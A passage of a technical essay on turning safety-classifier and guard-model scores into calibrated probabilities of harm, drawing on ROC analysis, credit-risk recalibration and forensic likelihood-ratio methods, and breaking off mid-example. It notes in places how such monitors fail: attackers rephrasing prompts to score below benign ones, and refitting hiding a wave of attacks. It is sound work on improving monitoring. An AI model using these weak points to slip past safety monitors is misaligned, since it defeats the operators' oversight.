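The operator sets each threshold to flag 0.1% of benign items. One benign item in 1,000 scores above 3.090, so that is the threshold for all three classifiers, and the share of harmful items above it is

$$\text{TPR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta - 3.090}{\sigma}\right)$$

With equal variances, for example, $\Delta$ is 2.326 and the share of harmful items caught is $\Phi(-0.764)$, or 22%. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a million items include 100 harmful ones and 999,900 benign ones, so each classifier raises about 1,000 false alarms. The equal-variance classifier catches 22 of the harmful items, so 22 of its roughly 1,022 flags are correct, or 2.2%.

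| $\sigma$ | $\Delta$ | $(\Delta - 3.090)/\sigma$ | Harmful items caught | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.839 | −2.502 | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 2.326 | −0.764 | 22% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 3.678 | 0.294 | 62% | 5.8% |

The classifiers have the same AUC, false-positive rate and base rate, but one catches 100 times as many harmful items as another.

For an item that scores exactly 3.090, the formula for unequal variances gives likelihood ratios of 10, 88 and 57 for the three classifiers, and so probabilities of 0.10%, 0.88% and 0.56%. The equal-variance classifier gives the highest probability, although a smaller share of its flags are correct than when $\sigma$ is 2. For an item that outscores all but one in 10,000 benign items, the likelihood ratios are 1.7, 382 and 504. The likelihood ratios therefore differ more towards the top of the scale, where rare harm has to be found.

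The AUC constrains this region weakly because the region is narrow. The strip of the ROC plot between false-positive rates of 0 and 0.1% has an area of 0.001, so it adds at most 0.001 to the AUC, whether the classifier catches nothing at those rates or nearly everything.

Sameni derives limits that make this precise. If one operating point has sensitivity $se$ (the true-positive rate) and specificity $sp$ (one minus the false-positive rate), then

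$$se \cdot sp \;\le\; \text{AUC} \;\le\; se + sp - se \cdot sp$$

An operator who knows the AUC can solve these inequalities for $se$. With an AUC of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier could catch anywhere from 0% to 95% of harmful items.

If we assume that the likelihood ratio rises with the score, the ROC curve never gets steeper from left to right, and the range narrows a little, to between 1% and 90%. At the lower limit, the curve is a straight line from the origin to a true-positive rate of 100% at a false-positive rate of 10%. At the upper limit, it rises steeply to a true-positive rate of 90% and then runs straight to the top right corner. Both curves have an AUC of 0.95.

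Some researchers report a different area for this reason. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), which tests probes for harmful requests, puts the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale and measures the area between 0.1% and 10%. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, this area is about 0.28, 0.51 and 0.75 for the three classifiers above, so it separates them well. But it is still a single number, it excludes false-positive rates below 0.1%, and it stays the same under any increasing transformation of the scores.

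AUC and detection rate are also only loosely connected in real monitors. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a monitor for high-stakes inputs that combined a probe with text features and had an AUC of 0.957. Its threshold was chosen on separate data to keep the false-positive rate under 5%. On the test data, the monitor caught 64% of high-stakes inputs with a false-positive rate of 0.7%. For that AUC and false-positive rate, the binormal model predicts a detection rate of 13% if $\sigma$ is 0.5, 48% if it is 1, and 75% if it is 2. The measured 64% would fit a $\sigma$ between 1 and 2, but this estimate rests on only a handful of false alarms.

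AUC can fall while performance at a chosen threshold improves. Gao retrained a monitor that predicts whether a language model will refuse a request, concentrating on false-positive rates up to 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. With the threshold set for a 10% false-positive limit, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false positives fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao calls this result exploratory because the test results were already known. A version aimed at a 5% limit caught fewer cases than before.

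### What one operating point gives

A published operating point says more than the AUC about an operator's flags, because it gives the likelihood ratio of a flag. The absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio too:

$$LR_{\text{flag}} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}, \qquad LR_{\text{no flag}} = \frac{1-\text{TPR}}{1-\text{FPR}}$$

With a base rate, these error rates give one probability for all flagged items and another for all the rest. This is a complete two-step calibration map, which is all an operator needs if a hosted service returns only a yes or no.

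Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, reports detection and false-positive rates for a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. A company engaged by the vendor commissioned and funded the study, though Tuzhykov reports that the vendor had no editorial control. The test messages were synthetic, and most of the harmless ones closely resembled harmful ones. On English messages, the detector for social engineering (manipulating people into handing over money or access) flagged 92.5% of harmful messages and 4.3% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 21.5 for a flag and 0.078 for no flag. If 1% of messages are harmful, a flagged message has an 18% probability of being harmful and an unflagged one 0.08%.

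The calculation fails when a test records no false alarms, because the likelihood ratio becomes infinite and every flag gets a probability of 100% at any base rate. The detector for gambling harm flagged 85.6% of harmful messages and none of the harmless ones. But there were fewer than 120 harmless English messages in the category, and Tuzhykov calculates that the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.2%. With that rate and a detection rate of 78.1%, the lower end of its range, the likelihood ratio is about 24. Only a fifth of flags might then be right at a base rate of 1%, and about 0.24% at a base rate of one in 10,000.

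Even a perfect AUC does not determine a detector's operating point. The same detector returns a risk score and a recommended action. In this test, the risk scores had an AUC of 1.000, so some threshold on them would have made no mistakes. But Tuzhykov counted a message as flagged only when the detector recommended an action, and by that rule it missed 14.4% of harmful messages.

An operator who has both an AUC and an operating point can check whether they agree under an assumed model. For the social engineering detector, they agree poorly. Under the equal-variance Gaussian model, its AUC of 0.952 corresponds to a $d'$ of 2.35 and its operating point to a $d'$ of 3.16. The median harmful message would have a likelihood ratio of 16 based on the AUC and 145 based on the operating point. Sampling error may explain much of the gap, since the false-positive rate comes from about five messages.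 The recommended action may also depend on more than the risk score. An operator with only one of these figures would not know that the likelihood ratio was uncertain by a factor of nine.

A flag's likelihood ratio also depends on the kinds of harmless messages in the test. Across all languages and categories, the service flagged 91% of harmful messages. It flagged 5.8% of harmless messages made by minimally editing a harmful one, 1.3% of ordinary messages on the same topics, and none of 99 unrelated everyday messages. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 16 against the edited messages and about 70 against the ordinary messages on the same topics. It is probably higher still against everyday messages, but 99 are too few to tell.

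### The slope of the ROC curve

The likelihood ratio of a flag is the likelihood ratio of an individual score, averaged over the benign items that score above the threshold. On the ROC plot, this average is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the operating point, whereas the likelihood ratio of a single score is the slope of the curve at the point where the threshold equals that score. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, point out that medical authors have often confused the two.

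One example is a blood sugar test for diabetes. Fasting blood sugar has a Gaussian distribution in both groups, with a mean of 89.7 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 5.0 in healthy people, and a mean of 99.7 and a standard deviation of 7.2 in people with diabetes. At a cut-off of 98, the test finds about 60% of people with diabetes and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 12.0. But a result of exactly 98 has a likelihood ratio of only 2.68. If 10% of the people tested have diabetes, the probability of diabetes is 57% for someone with a positive result, but 23% for someone whose result is exactly 98. A doctor who told the second person 57% would overstate their risk by more than a factor of two.

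A developer could prevent this mistake by publishing the ROC curve with its thresholds marked. The slope between two neighbouring points is then the likelihood ratio for the range of scores between their thresholds. Suppose a developer publishes three operating points for a guard model:

| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 1% |
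| 0.5 | 90% | 10% |

Subtracting each row from the next gives the share of each class in each range. For scores from 0.9 to 0.99, that is 30% of harmful items and 0.9% of benign ones, a likelihood ratio of 33. At a base rate of one in 1,000:

| Score | Share of harmful items | Share of benign items | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 40% | 0.1% | 400 | 29% |
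| 0.9 to 0.99 | 30% | 0.9% | 33 | 3.2% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 20% | 9% | 2.2 | 0.22% |
| Below 0.5 | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 0.01% |

From the 0.9 operating point alone, the operator would have given every item scoring above 0.9 a 6.5% probability of being harmful. That is twice the correct figure for an item at 0.92 and less than a quarter of the correct figure for one above 0.99. The correct figures required no Gaussian assumption and no labelling by the operator. They rely on the developer's labels, so they hold only if harmful and benign items have the same score distributions in the operator's traffic as in the developer's test.

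With enough points, this becomes isotonic regression, which uses the slopes of the curve's convex hull. Flach and Kull note in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* that a slope of $r$ corresponds to a probability of $\pi r/(\pi r + 1 - \pi)$, where $\pi$ is the base rate. Adding points stops helping once the ranges contain too few items of either class. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh caution that the slope at a single score is very hard to estimate without a large database.

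Most published curves have no thresholds on them. Such a curve still gives a probability for each rank. Huang, Pepe and Feng (2013), in *Logistic regression analysis with standardized markers*, replace a patient's marker value with $u$, the share of healthy people who have a higher value. They prove that

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \ln \text{ROC}'(u)$$

where $P$ is the probability of disease and $\text{ROC}'(u)$ is the slope of the ROC curve at a false-positive rate of $u$. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with the slope as the likelihood ratio. For the three classifiers with an AUC of 0.95, the slopes at $u = 0.001$ are the 10, 88 and 57 calculated above.

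Working with ranks helps when sources score on different scales. Huang and colleagues studied a urine test for prostate cancer in 576 men, half of whom had already had a negative biopsy. Cancer was more common among the men having their first biopsy, but the two groups had very similar ROC curves, so the researchers could fit one curve to both and use a separate base rate for each. An operator could reuse a guard model's ROC curve in the same way if it were equally stable across deployments, but attackers change their prompts to escape detection, which could change the curve.

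To apply the formula to a safety classifier, the operator needs $u$ for each score. Computing $u$ requires the distribution of benign scores in the operator's own traffic, which neither the AUC nor an unmarked ROC curve contains.

### From a mean and an AUC to a distribution of risks

There is one setting in which an AUC and a base rate do determine something as detailed as a whole distribution. Medical researchers often want to know how the risks from a prediction model are spread over patients, for example to work out how large a validation study should be. Published reports seldom include this, but most give the average risk and the AUC, which medical papers call the c-statistic. Sadatsafavi, Lee and Petkau (2024), in *Identification of distributions for risks based on the first moment and c-statistic*, prove that these two numbers are enough if four conditions hold:

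- The risks are calibrated.
- The distribution belongs to a known family of distributions between 0 and 1.
- Its cumulative distribution function $F$, where $F(x)$ is the share of patients with a risk of at most $x$, rises strictly and has no jumps.
- Any two quantiles, such as the median and the 90th percentile, are enough to pick out one member of the family.

The usual two-parameter families meet the last two conditions. They include the beta distribution and the logit-normal, in which the log odds of the risk are Gaussian.

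The proof rests on two areas. Write $m$ for the mean risk and $c$ for the AUC. The area under $F$ is always $1-m$. Because the risks are calibrated, patients with the outcome have a risk density proportional to $x f(x)$, and those without it have one proportional to $(1-x) f(x)$, where $f$ is the density over all patients. Putting these into the definition of the AUC and integrating gives the area under the square of $F$:

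$$\int_0^1 F(x)\,dx = 1-m, \qquad \int_0^1 F(x)^2\,dx = 1 - 2cm + (2c-1)m^2$$

For instance, if risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1, $F(x)$ would equal $x$. The areas would be 1/2 and 1/3, so the mean would be 1/2 and the AUC would be 5/6.

Suppose two different members of the family had the same mean. The areas under their curves would be equal, so the curves would have to cross. They could cross only once, because two distributions in the family that share two quantiles are the same. Let $F_1$ be the curve that is higher before the crossing and $F_2$ the other. The difference between their squares is $(F_1 - F_2)(F_1 + F_2)$. The factor $F_1 + F_2$ is larger after the crossing, so it gives more weight to the region where $F_1$ is lower. The area under $F_1^2$ is therefore smaller than the area under $F_2^2$, and the two AUCs must differ. Only one member of the family can have both the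 given mean and the given AUC.

The median or mode cannot replace the mean here. Sadatsafavi and colleagues show this by constructing families in which two different distributions share the same AUC and median, or the same AUC and mode.

Their software package, *mcmapper*, solves the two equations numerically. Its documentation uses the example of a model that predicts which patients hospitalised with COVID-19 will deteriorate. In a validation sample from London, 43% deteriorated and the AUC was 0.77. Assuming the risks are calibrated and follow a logit-normal distribution, the package gives log odds with a mean of −0.361 and a standard deviation of 1.184. The median risk is then 41%, with 10% of patients below 13% risk and 7% above 80%.

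Much of the detail derived from the mean and the AUC comes from the assumed family of risk distributions. The choice of family matters more when the outcome is rare. With a base rate of one in 10,000 and an AUC of 0.95, a logit-normal distribution puts about a fifth of harmful items above 1% risk, while a beta distribution puts about three in 10,000 harmful items above it. At such a low base rate, the logit-normal is almost the same as the equal-variance Gaussian model. Both families satisfy the theorem, and the mean and the AUC don't determine which one to use. Sadatsafavi and colleagues leave the choice to the investigator, who may be able to use a published histogram or the shape of the ROC curve.

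In tests with mean risks from 1% to 50% and AUCs from 0.51 to 0.99, the software recovered both the mean risk and the AUC to within 0.005. An error of 0.005 would be half of a 1% mean risk, and many safety problems have base rates well below 1%.

Even the correct distribution of risks is not enough to convert a score into a probability. In the COVID-19 example, the distribution shows that 7% of patients have a risk above 80%, but not which patients they are. Calibrated outputs would identify those patients without the distribution. To convert one patient's uncalibrated output into a risk, a doctor also has to know how many other patients have higher outputs.

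*Visualizing a marker's degrees of necessity and of sufficiency* plots the risk of dying in hospital in two ways. One graph plots it against a patient's age. The other, called a predictiveness curve, plots it against the patient's rank by predicted risk. Huang and Pepe (2007), in *A Parametric ROC Model Based Approach for Evaluating the Predictiveness*, show how to derive such a curve from a parametric ROC model and a known prevalence, without following a whole population. But to use the curve for a patient of 70, a doctor needs to know what share of patients are younger. For a safety classifier, unlabelled traffic provides the equivalent information, the rank of each score. Matching the ranks of scores to the ranks of risks then gives a map from scores to probabilities.

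The table lists what each published figure determines, provided that harmful and benign items score in deployment as they did in the test.

| Known figure | What it fixes | What an operator must add to get the probability for one score |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The average probability over the stream | The likelihood ratio of the score |
| AUC | The chance that a harmful item outscores a benign one | The base rate, the shape of the ROC curve and the score's rank among benign items |
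| Equal error rate | One point on the ROC curve, at an unknown threshold | The same as for the AUC |
| One operating point with its threshold | The likelihood ratios of a flag and of no flag | The base rate and the shapes of both score distributions; the base rate alone gives averages for flagged and unflagged items |
| Full ROC curve without thresholds | The likelihood ratio at each rank among benign items | The base rate and the score's rank among benign items |
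| Full ROC curve with thresholds | The likelihood ratio for each range of scores | The base rate |
| Base rate, AUC and a two-parameter family for calibrated risks | The distribution of risks over the stream | The score's rank in the stream, and the assumption that risk rises with the score |

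## Fitting a map from unlabelled scores, a base rate and an AUC

A stream of unlabelled scores shows where each score ranks in the traffic, information that a base rate and a published AUC don't provide. Banks have combined these three kinds of input for years. A lender knows every borrower's credit rating but not who will default next year, and it usually has a forecast of the overall default rate and an AUC from past defaults.

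### Rank matching

Suppose that a higher score always means a higher probability of harm. Sorting items by score then also sorts them by risk, so the score that 1% of traffic exceeds must correspond to the risk that 1% of traffic exceeds. If $F(s)$ is the share of traffic that scores at most $s$, and $G(x)$ is the share of traffic with a calibrated risk of at most $x$, the map is

$$P(H \mid s) = G^{-1}(F(s))$$

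Once the operator has chosen a suitable two-parameter family of risk distributions, the base rate and the AUC determine $G$, as Sadatsafavi and colleagues proved. In the logit-normal family, with $m$ and $\tau$ as the mean and standard deviation of the log odds, the map is a single line:

$$\text{log odds} = m + \tau\,\Phi^{-1}(F(s))$$

In the COVID-19 example, $m$ is −0.361 and $\tau$ is 1.184. A patient whose output is higher than 90% of the others has log odds of −0.361 + 1.184 × 1.282 = 1.16, or a risk of 76%. The calculation uses only the output's rank, so the result is the same even if an unknown increasing function has distorted the outputs.

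Tasche gives the general formula behind this, which uses a curve of the share of harmful items flagged against the share of *all* items flagged as the threshold falls. The probability of harm at a score is the base rate times the slope of the curve at that score. If flagging another 0.1% of traffic would catch another 5% of the harmful items, the slope there is 50. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the extra items then have an average probability of harm of 0.5%.

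If the two classes are Gaussian with equal variance, the operator needs only the mean $M$ and variance $V$ of the unlabelled scores. Tasche (2012), in *The art of probability-of-default curve calibration*, derives the three missing numbers, the class means $m_0$ and $m_1$ and the shared variance $v$:

$$c = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}), \qquad v = \frac{V}{1+\pi(1-\pi)c^2}$$

$$m_0 = M - \pi c\sqrt{v}, \qquad m_1 = M + (1-\pi)\,c\sqrt{v}$$

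Morrison's example had means of 3 and 6 and a variance of 1. With one harmful item in 1,000, the unlabelled scores have a mean of 3.003 and a variance of 1.009. The AUC of 0.983 gives $c = 3$, and the formulas return the original means and variance. The operator can therefore recover the map $3s - 13.5$ without labels.

But the formulas give a harmful mean of 6 only because the AUC implies that it is three standard deviations above the benign mean. If harmful items in this stream averaged 5 instead, the unlabelled mean would be 3.002 and the variance 1.004, and no operator would notice the difference.

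### Quasi moment matching

Real scores are seldom Gaussian, so Tasche's method for credit ratings, quasi moment matching, solves for the map numerically. It chooses the map's two parameters so that the resulting probabilities have the right average and the right AUC. It is called "quasi" because AUC, unlike the mean and variance, is not a moment of the probabilities. Tasche matches the AUC instead of the more conventional variance because the variance changes with the default rate and the AUC does not, so he thinks an AUC from past data is more likely to hold for the current portfolio.

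Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, writes the map as

$$T(u) = \Psi\!\left(a\,\Psi^{-1}(u) + b\right)$$

where $u$ is the classifier's original probability and $\Psi$ is a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. If $\Psi$ is the logistic sigmoid, this is Platt scaling. Using $\Phi$ gives a similar map.

With $q_1 \le q_2 \le \dots \le q_n$ as the new probabilities in increasing order, $\pi$ as the assumed base rate and $A$ as the assumed AUC, the two equations are

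$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = \pi, \qquad \frac{\sum_i q_i\left[\tfrac12(1-q_i) + \sum_{j<i}(1-q_j)\right]}{\sum_i q_i \,\sum_i (1-q_i)} = A$$

The left side of the second equation is the *implied AUC*. It treats an item with probability 0.2 as 0.2 of a harmful item and 0.8 of a benign one, and computes the AUC as usual. (The equation assumes distinct scores; tied pairs count as half.) Three items with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 have an implied AUC of 0.87. Changing these to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 keeps the order and the average but lowers the implied AUC to 0.59. An ordinary AUC, measured on labels, would be the same for both sets, but the implied AUC also depends on how far apart the probabilities are, so it can determine the slope of the map.

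Medical statisticians call this quantity the model-based c-statistic. *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve* (2020) proves that for a calibrated model, the implied and measured ROC curves converge as the sample grows. In one of its examples, true risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the measured AUC is 0.83. A model that overstates every risk by outputting its square root has the same measured AUC, but an implied AUC of 0.80. A model that outputs the square of every risk has an implied AUC of 0.875.

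An operator could solve the two equations as follows:

1. Collect unlabelled scores from the deployment stream and convert them to log odds.
2. Choose a trial slope $a$ above zero and find the $b$ that makes the average probability equal $\pi$. There is exactly one, because the average rises steadily with $b$.
3. Compute the implied AUC. If it is below $A$, increase $a$; if it is above $A$, reduce $a$. Then find $b$ again, and repeat until both targets match.

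Tasche warns that there may be no solution, or more than one. Tied scores can rule out a solution. Suppose a guard gives 5% of traffic a score of exactly 1 and the base rate is one in 10,000. The steepest possible map puts all the harmful items in that group, but about 5% of benign items are there too, and these ties limit the implied AUC to 0.975. An operator who assumes an AUC of 0.99 will find no matching map. A second solution is less of a worry if the slope must be positive, because two such maps with the same average cross only once and so can't have the same implied AUC. A solver that can try negative slopes may return a map that gives higher scores lower probabilities.

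A positive slope also means that the new probabilities rank prompts in the same order as the original scores, which Tasche regards as a strong assumption. If attackers find a phrasing that the classifier scores below benign prompts, no choice of $a$ and $b$ that keeps the slope positive will give those attacks a higher probability than the benign prompts.

Tasche tested the method on simulated borrowers in 1,000 runs. Each run estimated the AUC from a labelled sample of 25 defaulters and 250 survivors, then fitted the map to 300 new unlabelled borrowers using the true default rate of 2.5%. With 17 rating grades, the median error was 0.53 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for logistic regression fitted to the labelled sample and then adjusted to the new default rate. The AUC had therefore captured nearly all of the useful information in the labels. Both methods did worse when defaulters'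 scores had a standard deviation 25% larger than survivors', with median errors of 1.35 and 1.24 points. In that case the true probability did not always rise with the score, which neither map could represent.

### Starting from the ROC curve

The doubts about whether a solution exists led Tasche to a second version, which assumes a shape for the ROC curve instead of a shape for the map. The curve is the one that equal-variance Gaussian scores produce, and the AUC fixes its single parameter, which is $c$ again (the $d'$ of the equal-variance model). The probability of harm is then

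$$P(H \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\pi}{\pi}\exp\!\left(\dfrac{c^2}{2} - c\,\Phi^{-1}(F_0(s))\right)}$$

where $F_0(s)$ is the share of benign items that score at most $s$. The scores themselves don't have to be Gaussian, because $F_0$ turns each one into a rank before the formula uses it.

For the equal-variance classifier with an AUC of 0.95, $c$ is 2.326. An item that outscores 99.9% of benign items has $\Phi^{-1}(F_0(s)) = 3.090$, so its LLR is $2.326 \times 3.090 - 2.326^2/2 = 4.48$. This corresponds to a likelihood ratio of $e^{4.48} \approx 88$, which matches the value found earlier from the Gaussian densities. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the item's probability of harm is about 0.9%.

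The probability for this item depends more on the base rate than on the AUC. Raising the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98 moves the probability only from 0.5% to 1.2%, while a base rate five times higher moves it from 0.9% to 4.2%. Tasche found the opposite in the credit simulations, where a wrong AUC distorted the probabilities much more than a wrong default rate did. The AUC matters more at higher scores. For a score that only one benign item in 100,000 exceeds, the same change in AUC raises the probability from 4% to 26%.

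The formula needs the ranks of scores among benign items, but unlabelled traffic gives only their ranks among all items. Tasche closes the gap by iteration:

1. Treat all the traffic as benign, so that $F_0$ starts as the distribution of all scores.
2. Use the formula to compute each item's probability of harm.
3. Count each item as $1 - P(H \mid s)$ of a benign item, divide by $1-\pi$, and recompute $F_0$ from these weights.
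4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing.

There is no proof that this always converges. It converged in Tasche's numerical example, which suggests that it works as long as the base rate is low.

The highest score needs special treatment because no item lies above it, so $F_0$ is 1, $\Phi^{-1}(1)$ is infinite and the probability of harm is 100%. A fix by Van der Burgt, another credit-risk researcher, counts half of the items tied at a score, including the item itself, as lying above it. With an AUC of 0.95 and a base rate of one in 10,000, the highest-scoring item in a million then gets a probability of more than 40%. It gets that probability whatever it contains, even if the operator fitted the map on a day without attacks. Refitting the map every day with the same base rate would hide a wave of attacks, because the average probability would stay at one in 10,000.

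### All traffic in place of benign traffic

When harm is rare, an operator can often skip the iteration and use ranks among all items. At a base rate of one in 10,000, removing the harmful items barely changes the rank of most scores. In a million items of traffic, about 1,000 benign items and 22 of the 100 harmful items score above the item in the worked example. Including the harmful items raises the share above it from 0.1% to 0.102%.

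The approximation gets worse towards the top of the scale, where harmful items make up more of the traffic. The table uses the same AUC and base rate.

| Benign items that score higher | Probability using benign ranks | Probability using ranks in all traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12% | 11% |
| 1 in 10 million | 54% | 42% |

The shortcut always makes the probability too low. Harmful items above a score make that score look less unusual than it is, and in the last row two thirds of the items above the score are harmful. The iteration corrects this by giving those items less weight. The correction matters mainly for very large streams, since only about three items in 10 million score as high as the last row.

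Tasche likewise uses the whole portfolio in place of the surviving borrowers, and cautions that the approximation could be poor when the default rate is high. For a safety classifier, the share of harmful items could be high during a large attack or in a stream that an earlier filter has narrowed to suspicious items.

### Eight maps for one set of scores

Tasche's 2025 paper compares eight methods on a constructed example. Scores run from 0 to 16, like the 17 grades of a rating agency. The original data has a base rate of 1% and an AUC of 0.80. The new data is unlabelled and has a base rate of 5%, with scores that are lower on average and much more spread out.

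Three of the methods don't use the AUC. Capped scaling multiplies every probability by the same number and caps the results at 1. Label shift is the base-rate correction from the first section. The third method multiplies all the odds by the constant that brings the average probability to 5%. The other five methods are versions of quasi moment matching. One fits a straight line in the original probability instead of its log odds, and another uses the benign ranks from the ROC-based formula but adjusts a slope and an intercept to match both targets.

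| Method | Average probability | Implied AUC | Average square root of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped scaling | 5.0% | 0.950 | 0.132 |
| Label shift | 6.0% | 0.930 | 0.160 |
| Constant multiple of the odds | 5.0% | 0.932 | 0.142 |
| Matching, line in the probability | 5.0% | 0.802 | 0.179 |
| Matching, ROC-based | 4.9% | 0.799 | 0.191 |
| Matching, ROC-based with two parameters | 5.0% | 0.802 | 0.191 |
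| Matching, logistic map | 5.0% | 0.803 | 0.192 |
| Matching, normal map | 5.0% | 0.802 | 0.192 |

The first three methods keep the ratios between different scores' probabilities, or between their odds, from the original data. Because the new scores are more spread out, the same ratios produce more extreme probabilities, and the implied AUC rises from 0.80 to between 0.93 and 0.95. Unless the classifier has become much better, these probabilities are too extreme. Label shift also misses the 5% target because it assumes that the new scores are a mixture of the two original class distributions, and they are not.

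The last column stands in for bank capital rules, which apply a function shaped roughly like a square root to each borrower's probability of default. For a given average probability, a lower value means the probabilities are more unequal. All five versions nearly match both targets, but the straight-line version gives 0.179 while the other four give 0.191 or 0.192. A base rate, an AUC and a full set of unlabelled scores therefore don't fully determine the map.

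For rare harm this freedom is much larger. In 2008 Van der Burgt proposed an exponential curve for loan portfolios with few defaults. If $u$ is the share of all traffic that scores higher than an item, its probability of harm is

$$\frac{\pi\,\kappa\,e^{-\kappa u}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

At low base rates, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to $\kappa = 20$. At a base rate of one in 10,000, this map gives the item at the 99.9th percentile a probability of 0.2%, compared with 0.9% from the ROC-based formula. No item gets more than 0.2% from this map, while the ROC-based formula gives the top item in a million more than 40%. Both maps match the assumed base rate and AUC, and the operator cannot tell from the unlabelled scores which is right.

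Tasche recommends quasi moment matching partly because it is conservative for banks. Its flatter maps give higher values in the last column of the table, which raise capital requirements. The same maps may not be conservative for a safety team, because they lower the probabilities of the highest-scoring items, so fewer of them reach a fixed threshold for review.

### A test on 26 years of defaults

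The example has no true labels in the new data, so it can't show which of the eight maps is most accurate. Tasche's 2012 paper does test accuracy, using Moody's ratings of companies. For each year from 1987 to 2012, Tasche used four methods to forecast the default rate of every rating grade from the previous year's data and the true overall default rate, then ranked the methods from 1 (worst fit) to 4 (best).

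Quasi moment matching with the previous year's AUC came last of the four methods, with an average rank of 2.05 (higher is better). Scaling the likelihood ratios by a constant came first, with 2.76, and the other two methods averaged 2.58 and 2.61. In a smaller test on two years of Standard & Poor's ratings, quasi moment matching had come second in one year and first in the other.

Tasche suggests that the AUC may not have stayed constant. A reviewer of the paper noticed that ratings discriminated less well in years with many defaults, and the rank correlation between the default rate and a rescaled AUC was −0.64. The method that came first also amounts to multiplying the odds by a constant, which raised the implied AUC to 0.93 in the 17-grade example, so a rise in the implied AUC doesn't prove that a map is wrong. An operator who has only an AUC can't make this adjustment, but one who has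 the developer's full calibration map should probably try multiplying its odds by a constant before replacing it with a map fitted to an AUC.

### Bi-Gaussianized calibration

Forensic scientists have tested rank matching on real scores. Morrison's bi-Gaussianized calibration aims for the calibrated Gaussian pair of LLR distributions, whose only free parameter is the standard deviation $\sigma$. One variant computes $\sigma$ from the equal error rate, with the formula given earlier for $d'$. The method then sorts all the training scores together, ignoring their labels, and matches their ranks to those of the Gaussian pair:

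$$\text{LLR}(s) = Q^{-1}(\hat F(s))$$

Here $\hat F(s)$ is the weighted share of training scores up to $s$, and $Q$ is the distribution function of an equal mixture of the two Gaussians. The weighted median score gets an LLR of 0. The map always increases with the score, and it can be nonlinear where the scores are not Gaussian.

Morrison compared this with logistic regression and isotonic regression on two simulated datasets and two real ones. The voice data had 111 same-speaker and 9,719 different-speaker scores. The glass data, from comparisons of glass fragments, had 320 same-source and 51,040 different-source scores. The glass scores were extremely far from Gaussian. About 80% of the different-source scores were minus infinity because of numerical limits in the software, so Morrison set them all to the lowest finite score. The table gives the log-likelihood-ratio cost, where lower is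 better.

| Data | Bi-Gaussianized, from the equal error rate | Logistic regression | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal-variance Gaussian | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.220 |
| Simulated, one class skewed | 0.140 | 0.134 | 0.137 |
| Voices | 0.171 | 0.172 | 0.168 |
| Glass | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Using only a single error rate and a ranking worked about as well as fitting the map to every label. This is the best evidence so far that rank matching can work on scores that are not Gaussian. The equal error rate gave noisier estimates of $\sigma$ than the other variants Morrison carried forward, which first calibrate the scores with labels and then find the Gaussian pair with the same log-likelihood-ratio cost. In simulations with a true $\sigma$ of 3 and 100 same-source scores, the typical error in $\sigma$ was 0.20 from the equal error rate and 0.16 after logistic regression.

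But Morrison's version still needs labels in two places. One is the equal error rate, which came from the same labelled training data as the ranking. The other is the weighting, which depends on labels even though the sorting doesn't, because the method gives each class half of the total weight however many scores it has.

Applying the half-and-half mixture to raw traffic would cause a very large error. With an AUC of 0.95 and a base rate of one in 10,000, the item at the 99.9th percentile would get a likelihood ratio of about 12,000 and a probability of harm of 55%, instead of 0.9%. An operator can avoid this by leaving the traffic unweighted and giving the harmful Gaussian a weight of $\pi$ in the mixture and the benign one a weight of $1-\pi$. For scores without ties, this solves the same equations as Tasche's iteration, but in one step. Morrison did not test this version, and neither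 Morrison nor Tasche tested any of these methods on a safety classifier.

The glass data also show how far a rank-based map can extrapolate. The largest likelihood ratio was about $10^{15}$, from fewer than 52,000 scores. A separate method, which limits likelihood ratios to what the data can support, capped them at about 34,000 on the same data. Morrison suggests that reducing $\sigma$, for instance to 90% of its estimated value, would move all the LLRs towards zero, but did not try it.

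## Fitting a map from unlabelled or benign scores alone

Quasi moment matching needs a base rate and an AUC from a source other than the traffic. A mixture fit estimates both from the unlabelled scores by modelling them as two overlapping groups. If the operator also has a sample of known benign items, which are usually much easier to collect than harmful ones, a simpler method is to compare that sample's scores with the traffic's and attribute the difference to harmful items.

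### Treating the labels as hidden

Under the equal-variance Gaussian model, the density of scores in unlabelled traffic is

$$f(s) = \pi\,\mathcal{N}(s;\,m_1, v) + (1-\pi)\,\mathcal{N}(s;\,m_0, v)$$

The four unknowns are the two class means, $m_0$ and $m_1$, the shared variance $v$ and the base rate. The operator looks for the values that make the observed scores most probable, then puts the means and variance into the straight-line formula for the LLR.

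The usual algorithm is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The first calculates each item's probability of harm from the current parameters. The second recalculates the parameters, using those probabilities as fractional labels.

Take five scores: 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. The starting guess is a benign mean of 2, a harmful mean of 6, a variance of 4 and a base rate of 50%. The LLR is then $s - 4$, which gives these probabilities:

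| Score | Counted as harmful | Counted as benign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
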